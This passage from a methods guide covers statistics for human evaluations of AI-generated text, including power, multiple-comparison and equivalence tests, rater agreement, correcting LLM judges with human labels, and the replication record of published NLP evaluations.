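Card and colleagues found that many human evaluations were probably too small. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a major language technology conference in 2019. In 69% of the experiments, people judged 100 items or fewer, most commonly with three ratings per item. They then estimated typical variation from several large datasets and simulated a study with three workers and 100 items under higher and lower variability. With higher variability, which matched most of the datasets, the study had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Even with lower variability, detecting a difference of 0.3 points took ten or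 more workers per item.

They therefore recommend more workers per item in particular. This is compatible with the table above because the studies start with different numbers of workers and items. With three workers and 100 items, workers are scarce, and one person's unusual taste can decide the result. The condolence study has 400 raters and only 40 situations, so situations are scarce instead.

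More recent surveys have found little improvement. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer AI-generated texts. Among papers that reported these figures, the medians were 170 samples and three annotators. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size. In Card and colleagues' 2019 sample, 24% of experiments reported some form of significance test, but the two surveys counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that practice has got worse.

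Some studies outside that sample report their power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tests ways to measure whether two legal sentences have the same meaning, reports a power of 0.33 for the comparison between its two best methods. An experiment with that power would miss a real difference of the assumed size about two times out of three. This is more useful to know before collecting the data. Card and colleagues also advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, because a noisy result produces an equally noisy estimate of power.

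### Testing several attributes

If raters judge several attributes, the chance of at least one false positive rises. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less, even when the attributes are related. Researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with .05 divided by the number of tests. If it is no larger than that, the result is significant, and they compare the next p-value with .05 divided by one fewer. They continue until a p-value is too large, then treat that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

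| Attribute | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | .004 | .05/4 = .0125 | Yes |
| Sincerity | .020 | .05/3 = .0167 | No |
| Appropriateness | .030 | Not tested | No |
| Clarity | .200 | Not tested | No |

Without the correction, three of the four results would count as significant. In Candello and colleagues' study, which ran 16 tests of rater characteristics, the effect of first language would remain significant after the correction, but that of annotation experience would not. Researchers who name a single main outcome in the registration don't need to apply the correction to it, which is a good reason to choose one.

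Holm's method doesn't fix p-values that were already too small. Tabach's results for the two sides of the remote work debate (p = .012 and .008) would both remain significant after the correction, but they come from the same test, which doesn't account for clustering.

### Showing that texts are indistinguishable

Researchers who want to claim that two texts are indistinguishable need an equivalence test. A non-significant result doesn't show that the texts are the same, because a small study will miss most differences.

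To test whether the chatbots are equivalent, the researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. For the condolence study this might be 0.3 points in either direction. They then run two tests, to see whether the gap is significantly below +0.3 and whether it is significantly above −0.3. If both succeed, the chatbots count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. With an observed gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.092, the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.20, so the chatbots would be equivalent with a margin of 0.3 but not with one of 0.15. The researchers need to register the margin, because they could make almost any two chatbots count as equivalent by choosing a wide enough one afterwards.

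Tabach describes the warned and unwarned writers as indistinguishable on every measured feature of their texts, such as sentence length and the use of "I", because the distributions overlap. With nine writers in one group and twelve in the other, the 90% confidence interval for any feature would extend about three-quarters of a standard deviation either side of the observed difference. Even if the two groups' averages were identical, the true difference could be substantial. The paper's suggestion that judges noticed something the measures could not capture is therefore premature.

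For a claim that people can't tell AI text from human text, the margin applies to accuracy. Researchers might decide that anything between 45% and 55% is close enough to guessing. The confidence interval still has to account for variation among texts and among raters. Otherwise, many judgments about a few texts will make it far too narrow.

### When raters disagree

Researchers often report a measure of inter-rater agreement as evidence that their ratings are good. Most such measures correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is:

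kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when raters usually agree. Suppose two people sort messages into "warm" and "not warm", and each calls 90% of them warm. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 86% of the time, kappa is only 0.04/0.18 = 0.22. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends reporting the plain percentage too, to check whether a low score has this cause. It also recommends looking at agreement item by item, since a few difficult texts may account for most of the disagreement.

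Many papers don't report how well their annotators agreed, so readers can't check it. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported agreement. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 1,603 papers and also found that agreement values were often missing, especially in evaluations of models.

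An average of many ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree little. In the condolence example, 10% of the variance lies between messages, so two people's ratings of the same message correlate at only about 0.10. If *ρ* is this correlation, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is *kρ*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). For 50 raters this is 5/5.9 = 0.85, so a second group of 50 would put the messages in much the same order. For three raters, the most common number in Mei and colleagues' survey, it is only 0.25.

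A low agreement score can come from unclear instructions, careless raters or real differences in taste, and Mei and colleagues point out that the score alone can't show which. One way to find out is to have raters score a few of the same messages again later. If people agree with their own earlier ratings but not with each other, they probably have different tastes, and the study needs more raters and a description of how they differ. If they don't agree with themselves either, the question may be vague or the raters may not be paying attention, so the study needs a better question or better screening.

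An average rating can hide disagreement that the company needs to know about. A message that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the raters give 7 and half give 3, but the second is much riskier to send to a grieving person. Pandita and colleagues argue that merging ratings into a single score discards this information, and they favour publishing each rater's answers separately.

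The mixed model can also estimate how much preferences vary between raters. Suppose raters find chatbot A 0.4 points warmer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between raters. If these differences are normally distributed, about 21% of raters find chatbot B warmer. The company could check whether those raters have something in common, such as age, religion or a recent bereavement, before it sends everyone messages from chatbot A.

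## Combining measures, ratings and written reasons

When a study collects text measures, ratings and comments, researchers can use the ratings to correct an automatic score. The text measures can suggest which features of a message readers respond to, and the comments can suggest why.

### Correcting a judge with human ratings

Suppose the company wants to know what share of chatbot A's messages people would call warm. An LLM judge labels 70% of 2,000 messages warm. The researchers draw another 200 messages at random from the same source and have both the judge and people label them. The judge labels 68% of these warm, and people label 58% warm. The judge's figure is 10 points higher than people's, so the researchers subtract 10 points from its 70% for the first 2,000 messages and get an estimate of 60%.

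This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for averages, medians and regression coefficients. For an average, the formula is:

corrected average = judge's average on the unrated texts + average of (human − judge) on the rated texts

The estimate has no systematic error relative to the human labels, however biased the judge is. Its uncertainty comes from both sets of texts. With *N* unrated and *n* rated texts:

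variance of the estimate = variance of (judge) / *N* + variance of (human − judge) / *n*

The second term is usually the larger one because *n* is small. To calculate it, the researchers need to know how often the judge and people disagreed. Suppose they disagreed on 36 of the 200 messages, of which only the judge called 28 warm and only people called the other eight warm. The variance of the difference is then 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.21/2,000 + 0.17/200), or about 3.1 percentage points.

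| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 messages | 70% | 68–72% |
| People alone, 200 messages | 58% | 51–65% |
| Corrected judge | 60% | 54–66% |
| Corrected judge, tuned | 59% | 54–65% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong number. The corrected estimate is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone, a gain equivalent to labelling about 55 more messages by hand. If the bias had still been 10 points but the judge and people had disagreed on more than about 23% of the messages, the researchers would have done better to use the human labels alone.

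The tuned version in the last row avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight when it predicts human labels poorly. With the best weight here, about 0.61, the 200 labels become as informative as about 314. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods with an older correction from medical testing, which relies on separate estimates of the judge's two error rates. They prove that even the untuned version is more precise than the older method in large samples.

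### When the correction saves little

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried an early form of this idea, called control variates, on summaries and answers to questions. It reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13%. Their theory explains why. If a program has already scored a very large number of texts, the share of ratings saved is:

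share saved = *r*² / (1 + *g*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the automatic score and the average opinion of many raters, and *g* is the variance among ratings of the same text divided by the variance between texts. Weak metrics and noisy ratings both reduce the number of ratings saved. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, *g* was about 1, so even a perfect metric would have saved only half the ratings. When people corrected the summary instead, and quality was measured by how much they changed, *g* fell to 0.36.

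Warmth ratings are much noisier. In the condolence study, only 10% of the variance is between messages. With one rating per message, *g* is therefore 9, and even a perfect judge would reduce the ratings needed by only 10%. With 50 ratings per message, *g* falls to 0.18, and a judge with a correlation of 0.68, as for empathy in the study of stories described earlier, would reduce the ratings needed by 39%. But spreading the same 2,000 ratings over many more messages could help more than using the judge.

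*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when a study compares two chatbots, the share of human ratings a judge saves is roughly the square of a correlation. The correlation is between how much better people rate one chatbot's output than the other's for the same input and how much better the judge scores it. A correlation of 0.3 therefore saves about 9% of the ratings. A judge might correctly predict that messages about a child's death get lower ratings than messages about the death of a retirement-age parent, but this would not help the comparison, because both chatbots write about both situations.

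The method also depends on how the researchers choose the messages that people label. Suppose half the messages are long, and the judge overrates those by 20 points but has no bias on short ones. A random sample would reveal the average bias of 10 points. If the researchers had people label only short messages to save money, they would find no bias and leave the estimate at 70%. They also shouldn't use the same 200 human labels to tune the judge's prompt and to correct its estimate, because the judge would look more accurate on those messages than it is on the rest.

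The judge's prompt must stay the same throughout, because changing it can change the judge's bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that accepted or rejected answers after seeing a few labelled examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, its acceptance rate rose to as much as 29.5 points above the human consensus. An equal majority of rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

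Researchers now use the correction for AI products too. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to ranked search results, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes. But none of these methods can correct the raters' biases, which is one reason *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects to treating human labels as a gold standard.

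### Linking text measures to readers' responses

A text measure can also help explain a human outcome. In the largest example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team also randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or provide facts and evidence.

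GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers examined 198 of the messages. Their claim counts correlated 0.87 with the models', and their accuracy scores correlated 0.84. This agreement is good, but the messages all came from one model, and the team chose them to cover the full range of claim counts and accuracy evenly. A wide range tends to raise correlations, so agreement on typical messages may be lower.

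The instruction to provide facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, the average number of claims correlated 0.76 with persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The team had preregistered both of these estimates and the overall analysis of whether larger models persuade better. The paper labels its separate analyses of model size for different types of model as not preregistered.

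Preregistration rules out that the team searched many text measures for one that worked, but it doesn't show that claims cause persuasion. Because the team assigned the instructions at random, we can conclude that the instruction to provide facts increased both the number of claims and persuasion. But that instruction may also have made the model sound more expert or write more, and either could have increased persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, and it describes averages for each instruction rather than individual conversations.

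Another of the team's results suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion made open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

Directly changing the suspected cause gives stronger evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limited an AI to the message length and typing speed of elite human debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment fell by 6 to 7. These results fit the idea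 that information drives persuasion, but the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, but a cleaner test would vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed fixed.

The condolence researchers could run such a test cheaply. If messages that mention a detail about the dead person get higher warmth ratings, the detail might cause the warmth, or some situations might both supply more details and inspire kinder messages. The researchers could make two versions of each message, one with the detail and one with an equally long general sentence, and assign raters to them at random. Mediation analysis, which *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* applies to fiction, can estimate how much of an effect passes through a measured feature, but only if no unmeasured feature influences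 both that feature and the rating.

### Coding the written reasons

Before the two readers start on the condolence study's 400 sampled comments, they need a codebook, which is a list of themes with rules for applying them. Commonly, both read about 50 other comments, note recurring points and agree on a short list of themes. For each theme, they write a definition and give an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't. For "sounds like a greeting card", the comment "could have been sent to anyone" would count, but "a bit formal" would not.

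The coders then label another 50 comments separately and calculate kappa for each theme, because average agreement can be high even when they understand one theme differently. If agreement on a theme is poor, they rewrite its definition and test it on new comments. Once they are satisfied, they finalize the codebook and each code all 400 comments. They report agreement before discussing any differences. They exclude the comments they used to write the codebook from the results, since the themes will fit those comments unusually well.

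Only then do the researchers match the themes with the scores. The results might look like this:

| Theme | Share of comments on A | Share of comments on B | Average warmth, theme mentioned | Average warmth, theme not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers practical help | 30% | 10% | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Mentions the dead person | 25% | 25% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Sounds like a greeting card | 20% | 40% | 4.1 | 5.1 |
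| Too long | 18% | 2% | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Mentions of the dead person go with higher ratings, but they are equally common for both chatbots, so they probably don't explain why A scores higher. Offers of help and greeting-card language are more likely explanations. Raters often call A's messages too long, but the raters who say this give them scores no lower than average.

The table can't show that any theme caused a rating. Someone who disliked a message for reasons they couldn't name may have written "greeting card" to justify their rating. A rater who doesn't mention length may still have been influenced by it. The comments are also clustered, like the ratings, so ten complaints about the same message are weaker evidence than ten complaints about different messages.

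A language model could code thousands of comments in minutes, but the choice of model and prompt gives researchers a new way to reach the result they want. In the replication of 37 text-labelling tasks described earlier, Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among models and prompts could hide 98.1% of real differences and reverse the direction of 68.3%. The risk of an accidental wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for identifying political ideology or how a text frames an issue, tasks closer to coding reasons. They had removed texts that human coders disagreed about, so ordinary comments may be harder to code.

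Small human samples did surprisingly well in these tests. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the hypotheses with no real effect produced false positives. Adding model labels without a correction raised this to 30–40%. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate, but they raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

The condolence researchers should therefore have people code the comments if there are only 400. If they want a model to code thousands, they should register the codebook, model and prompt, have people code a random sample, and use those human codes to correct the model's totals. They could also use Thomas and colleagues' protocol and register the coding for the next model to be released. That protocol suits this task because the model only has to decide whether each theme is present.

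### When the evidence disagrees

Text measures, ratings and reasons led to different conclusions in a study of scientific writing. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took 3,000 passages from language technology papers and asked GPT-3.5 to improve them. The edited versions had longer words, more words that people learn later in life, and a less varied vocabulary. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs of passages, and two of them judged each pair. Miletić and Falk then interviewed five of the researchers.

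The experts found the edited passages clearer, by 0.44 points on a scale from −2 to 2, although one might infer from the word measures that they were harder to read. The experts also found them more exciting (0.25 points) and slightly more authentic (0.12), but ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Yet the five interviewees generally expressed negative attitudes towards AI writing.

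These results don't necessarily conflict. Experts are used to long technical words, so word length may be a poor measure of clarity for them. The experts rated particular passages whose source they had to guess, while the interviews were about AI writing in general. The five interviewees may also have differed from the other 15 experts. Comparing the interviewees' attitudes with their own ratings, rather than with the ratings of all 20 experts, would better test whether the results conflict.

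The ratings have weaknesses too. Miletić and Falk picked the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 whose two versions ranked as most different, so the results may not apply to light editing. They also treated about 400 ratings from 20 people as independent in their tests. The preference for clarity is large enough that it would probably remain in a better analysis, but the result for authenticity (p = .019) might not.

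When different kinds of evidence disagree, which to trust depends on the attribute. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Fact-checking is therefore better evidence of accuracy, but researchers should rely on readers' own responses to judge whether a message makes people feel cared for. They can't use a corrected judge score to settle a disagreement with the ratings, because they used ratings to correct it.

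Researchers should decide how to combine measures, ratings and written reasons before they see the results. Otherwise, they could build the paper around whichever one shows a significant difference and describe the other two as less sensitive. Requiring a significant difference on all three would prevent this but would miss many real differences. If the tests were independent and each had 80% power, all three would detect a real difference only 51% of the time.

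The condolence researchers could register these rules instead:

- The warmth ratings decide which chatbot is warmer. Judge scores and comments can't overturn them.
- If the uncorrected judge scores favour the other chatbot, the paper reports this in the abstract, and two people examine the 20 messages on which the judge and raters differ most.
- If chatbot A wins but its lead falls below 0.2 points in the comparison with a word limit, the paper says that A's advantage depends largely on length.
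- If at least 10% of comments on the winning chatbot make the same complaint, the paper reports the complaint alongside the main result.

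## Whether the results hold when the study is repeated

If the condolence study finds that chatbot A is warmer, another team could check the result in several ways. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) notes that researchers use terms such as "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently, so it helps to say exactly what the team repeats.

| What the team repeats | What stays the same | What this tests |
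|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Texts and ratings | Whether the calculations are correct |
| The rating, with new people | Texts | Whether the result depended on those raters |
| The whole study, with new texts | Models and design | Whether the result depended on those texts |
| The whole study, with newer models | Design | Whether the result still applies |

As the earlier power calculations showed, recruiting new raters can't correct for a set of texts that is unrepresentative by chance. If ratings vary as much as in those calculations and the team recruits 400 new raters for the same 80 messages, the gap between the chatbots will change by less than about 0.1 points in 95% of repeats. If the team also uses new messages, the gap could change by up to about 0.26 points.

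Repeating a study with the same raters wouldn't produce identical scores. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when asked again after a short interval. Middling ratings tend to be less stable than extreme ones.

### Why most evaluations can't be repeated

The ReproHum project set out to repeat published human evaluations in language technology and learn what makes their results reproducible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022. They removed papers without a suitable evaluation, including any that would cost over $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The number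 of raters was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of rater, such as student or crowd worker, was unclear in 37.

The team then emailed authors about all 116 papers. Only 39% replied, and the replies provided enough information to continue with just 20 papers. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and the files had not survived. After further rounds of questions, the team had complete details for 20 experiments from 15 papers.

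A separate check supports the 5% estimate. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, searched 20 randomly chosen papers for the texts that raters saw and the form they filled in, and found both for only one. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval extends only to about 25%.

ReproHum selected six experiments to repeat and found problems in five of them. The problems included:

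- published scores that made some systems look better or worse than they were
- a total number of texts that didn't match the files
- a mistake that left the texts unshuffled, although the researchers had meant to randomise their order
- very different workloads for raters who, according to the paper, had done equal numbers of judgments
- improvised attention checks for only some raters, with no removal of the work they had done before failing
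- a method of combining judgments that favoured one rater's answers instead of averaging them

Rerunning the analysis from the original files could expose several of these errors. Preregistration would discourage researchers from improvising checks or favouring one rater, but it would not prevent a mistake in the code that shuffles the texts.

Recent papers still omit many of the details that matter for repeating a study. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers for 20 such details. Although they gave credit for any mention of a detail, the median paper reported seven and none reported all 20. Only 29% mentioned payment.

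### Results of the 2025 repeats

ReproNLP was a series of shared tasks (exercises in which several research teams take on the same problem) for repeating published evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six evaluations. Each repeat covered one attribute.

Their main measure of closeness is CV*, a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. It expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their average, after shifting the scale so that its lowest value is 0. For one original score and one repeat, it is almost exactly:

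CV* = 100 × difference between the two scores / average of the two scores

For example, one system that wrote questions about children's stories scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. The scale started at 1, and shifting it to start at 0 gives scores of 3.71 and 2.85, so CV* is 100 × 0.86/3.28 ≈ 26. Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and higher values poor. They also count how many pairs of systems rank in the same order in both studies.

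| What raters judged | Average CV* | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether more positive rewrites kept the meaning | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 33.9 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
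| Factual errors in definitions | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

The two measures can give conflicting results. In the readability study, the new raters scored every system more strictly but ranked them in the same order. In the condolence study, the scores could stay close while the order changed. If chatbot A scored 4.8 and then 4.7, while chatbot B scored 4.6 and then 4.8, CV* would be about 3 for A and 5 for B. Both values count as good, even though B overtook A in the repeat. Belz and colleagues have never seen a low CV* combined with a very different ranking, but it is a real risk when a study compares only two similar systems.

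Checking whether both studies were significant is also misleading. Suppose the original condolence study finds a significant gap of 0.3 points and a repeat with new messages finds a nonsignificant gap of 0.1. Chance alone would make two such studies differ by at least 0.2 points about one time in eight. The team should compare the two gaps directly and report the uncertainty of the difference.

Across 26 evaluations from the 2023 to 2025 rounds, scores from the original and repeat studies were generally closer when there were more raters and fewer possible answers. CV*, which is lower when scores are closer, averaged 16 when raters compared texts and 23 when they rated them directly. Some of this difference may arise because one system's gain is another's loss when raters have to choose, so a strict group can't lower every score. The evaluations also differed in many ways, so these patterns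 don't show which design choice made the difference.

### Language models as tie-breakers

For three of the six evaluations, at least one repeat contradicted the original. Belz and colleagues also gave the task to language models as a "sanity check", using nearly the same instructions and as many models per text as there had been human raters. They stress that a human study isn't necessarily flawed if it disagrees with the models, because its raters may have been unusual.

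The check was most informative for the scientific definitions. In the original study, human raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, while those in the repeat found errors in 57%, 51% and 54%. The models' ratings gave error rates of 25%, 35% and 85%, which put the systems in the same order as the original study. Each study had only two human raters, so an unusual pair could easily explain the disagreement between the two studies.

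For overall summary quality, the models' rankings agreed with the original study and one of the two repeats. Belz and colleagues count this case as settled too, but the evidence is very thin. There were only two systems, and the models gave them nearly equal average ranks, 1.33 and 1.35.

It remained unclear whether the original rewriting study or its repeat was right. The models ranked 10 of 15 pairs in the same order as the original and 9 in the same order as the repeat, but their scores were closer to the repeat's. Models can also share a bias with one group of raters, so their agreement with that group doesn't prove it right.

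Belz and colleagues say the 2025 round was probably the last, and there is no sign of one in 2026. BlackboxNLP, a workshop in the same field, has a separate 2026 Reproducibility Challenge, which tests whether published findings extend to other datasets, languages and settings.

### A repeat that disagreed with the original

The unresolved study concerned sentiment transfer, which means rewriting a sentence to change its tone while keeping the rest of its meaning. Reif and colleagues (2022) tested ways of prompting a language model to do this. Six professional raters scored how well the meaning survived, on a scale up to 100. *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated the part in which systems made 50 sentences more positive, using the same texts but six new raters recruited on Prolific.

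| Source of the rewrite | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model told only to paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.6 |
| Older system based on translation | 86.8 | 73.4 |
| Model shown examples of other style changes | 86.5 | 65.0 |
| Older system trained with rewards | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| People | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Model with a simple instruction | 69.7 | 49.7 |

In the repeat, the average score fell from 84 to 63, and the paraphrases went from first place to last. Reif and colleagues had concluded that their method, the one with examples, was comparable to human rewriting and to both older systems. In the repeat, human rewriting scored almost ten points higher than their method, and both older systems also scored higher. The original scores are estimates, accurate to about 0.3 points, because Onderková and colleagues measured them from the bars in a published chart.

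Both studies used the same texts, so different texts can't explain the change. A saving error had corrupted some ratings for nine outputs, but Onderková and colleagues calculated that this increased the standard error of the averages by only about 3.5%. Agreement between raters was low (an alpha of about 0.10). It never rose significantly when they left out each rater in turn, so one careless rater probably wasn't the cause.

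Onderková and colleagues could not rule out that the lack of a training session affected their results. The original raters had practised on ten examples and asked questions, which matters for a task where they have to ignore an intended change in tone. The original paper didn't report how much its raters agreed, so nobody can tell whether they were more consistent. Onderková and colleagues also suggest that people may expect more of AI than they did in 2021, when the original ratings took place.

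Each study had only six raters, so chance is harder to rule out than the significance tests imply. If individual raters' average scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the averages of two groups of six would differ by 21 points or more about 7% of the time. But a stricter group would lower all the scores by similar amounts, and the paraphrases fell by 45 points while the human rewrites fell by 11.

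Higher expectations of AI don't easily explain this pattern either, since scores for the older automatic systems fell much less than scores for the paraphrases. The pattern might instead come from a difference in what raters were asked. The original raters scored meaning, fluency and how well each rewrite achieved the new tone, while the new raters scored only meaning. The new raters may have given paraphrases lower meaning scores because they had nowhere else to record that the text hadn't become more positive. Neither study can test this, but a new one could randomly assign raters to answer one question or all three, with or without training.

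Recruiting different people doesn't always change the result. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, repeated the paraphrase study, which asked raters which of two texts was closer in meaning. Recruitment and platform differed from the original study, but all four systems ranked in the same order. The repeat had 120 raters, so the choice format may not be the only reason the ranking held.

### Datasheets and preregistrations

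Much of the missing information that ReproHum had to request would fit on a standard form. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which has five parts:

- **Sources:** the paper, the materials and a contact person.
- **Systems:** their inputs, outputs, task and languages.
- **Texts, raters and design:** how many texts there are and how the researchers chose them, who the raters are, what training and pay they receive, what they see, and how the researchers check quality.
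- **Attributes:** the exact definition, question and scale for each one, and how well raters agreed.
- **Ethics:** questions about ethical aspects of the study.

The new version splits up questions that people often answered incompletely. For example, one question about the type of rater became four, which cover expertise, payment, whether the researchers knew any of the raters, and whether any researchers rated texts themselves.

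A datasheet describes a study in enough detail for others to repeat it. It can also form part of a preregistration, which commits researchers to a plan beforehand. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the study for this purpose and updating it afterwards if, say, the number of raters had to change. But the online form stays on the researcher's computer, so it has no public time stamp unless the researcher uploads it to a registry. The preregistration still needs a stated hypothesis and a rule for which result would support it.

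Even a completed datasheet can be ambiguous. Belz and colleagues found that authors often described details too generally for others to follow. They suggest asking an outsider to fill in the form and note where they get stuck. The condolence researchers could do this during the pilot, then attach the datasheet to their registration.

### Whether preregistered evaluations repeat better

No available evidence shows that preregistered evaluations of AI text replicate better than others. ReproNLP did not compare the two, and few of the studies it repeated are likely to have been preregistered, because preregistration was rare in the field. The evidence from psychology and economics is mixed and mostly concerns published results rather than replications.

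Preregistration should help when the original result came from trying several analyses. It would help less with the problems ReproHum encountered most, such as lost files, programming mistakes and very small groups of raters, unless the plan also led researchers to recruit more raters and publish their materials.

Testing directly whether preregistration makes results more likely to replicate would take a large project. If 50% of ordinary evaluations and 70% of preregistered ones replicated, researchers would need to repeat about 93 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By comparison, ReproNLP covered 26 evaluations in its last three rounds.
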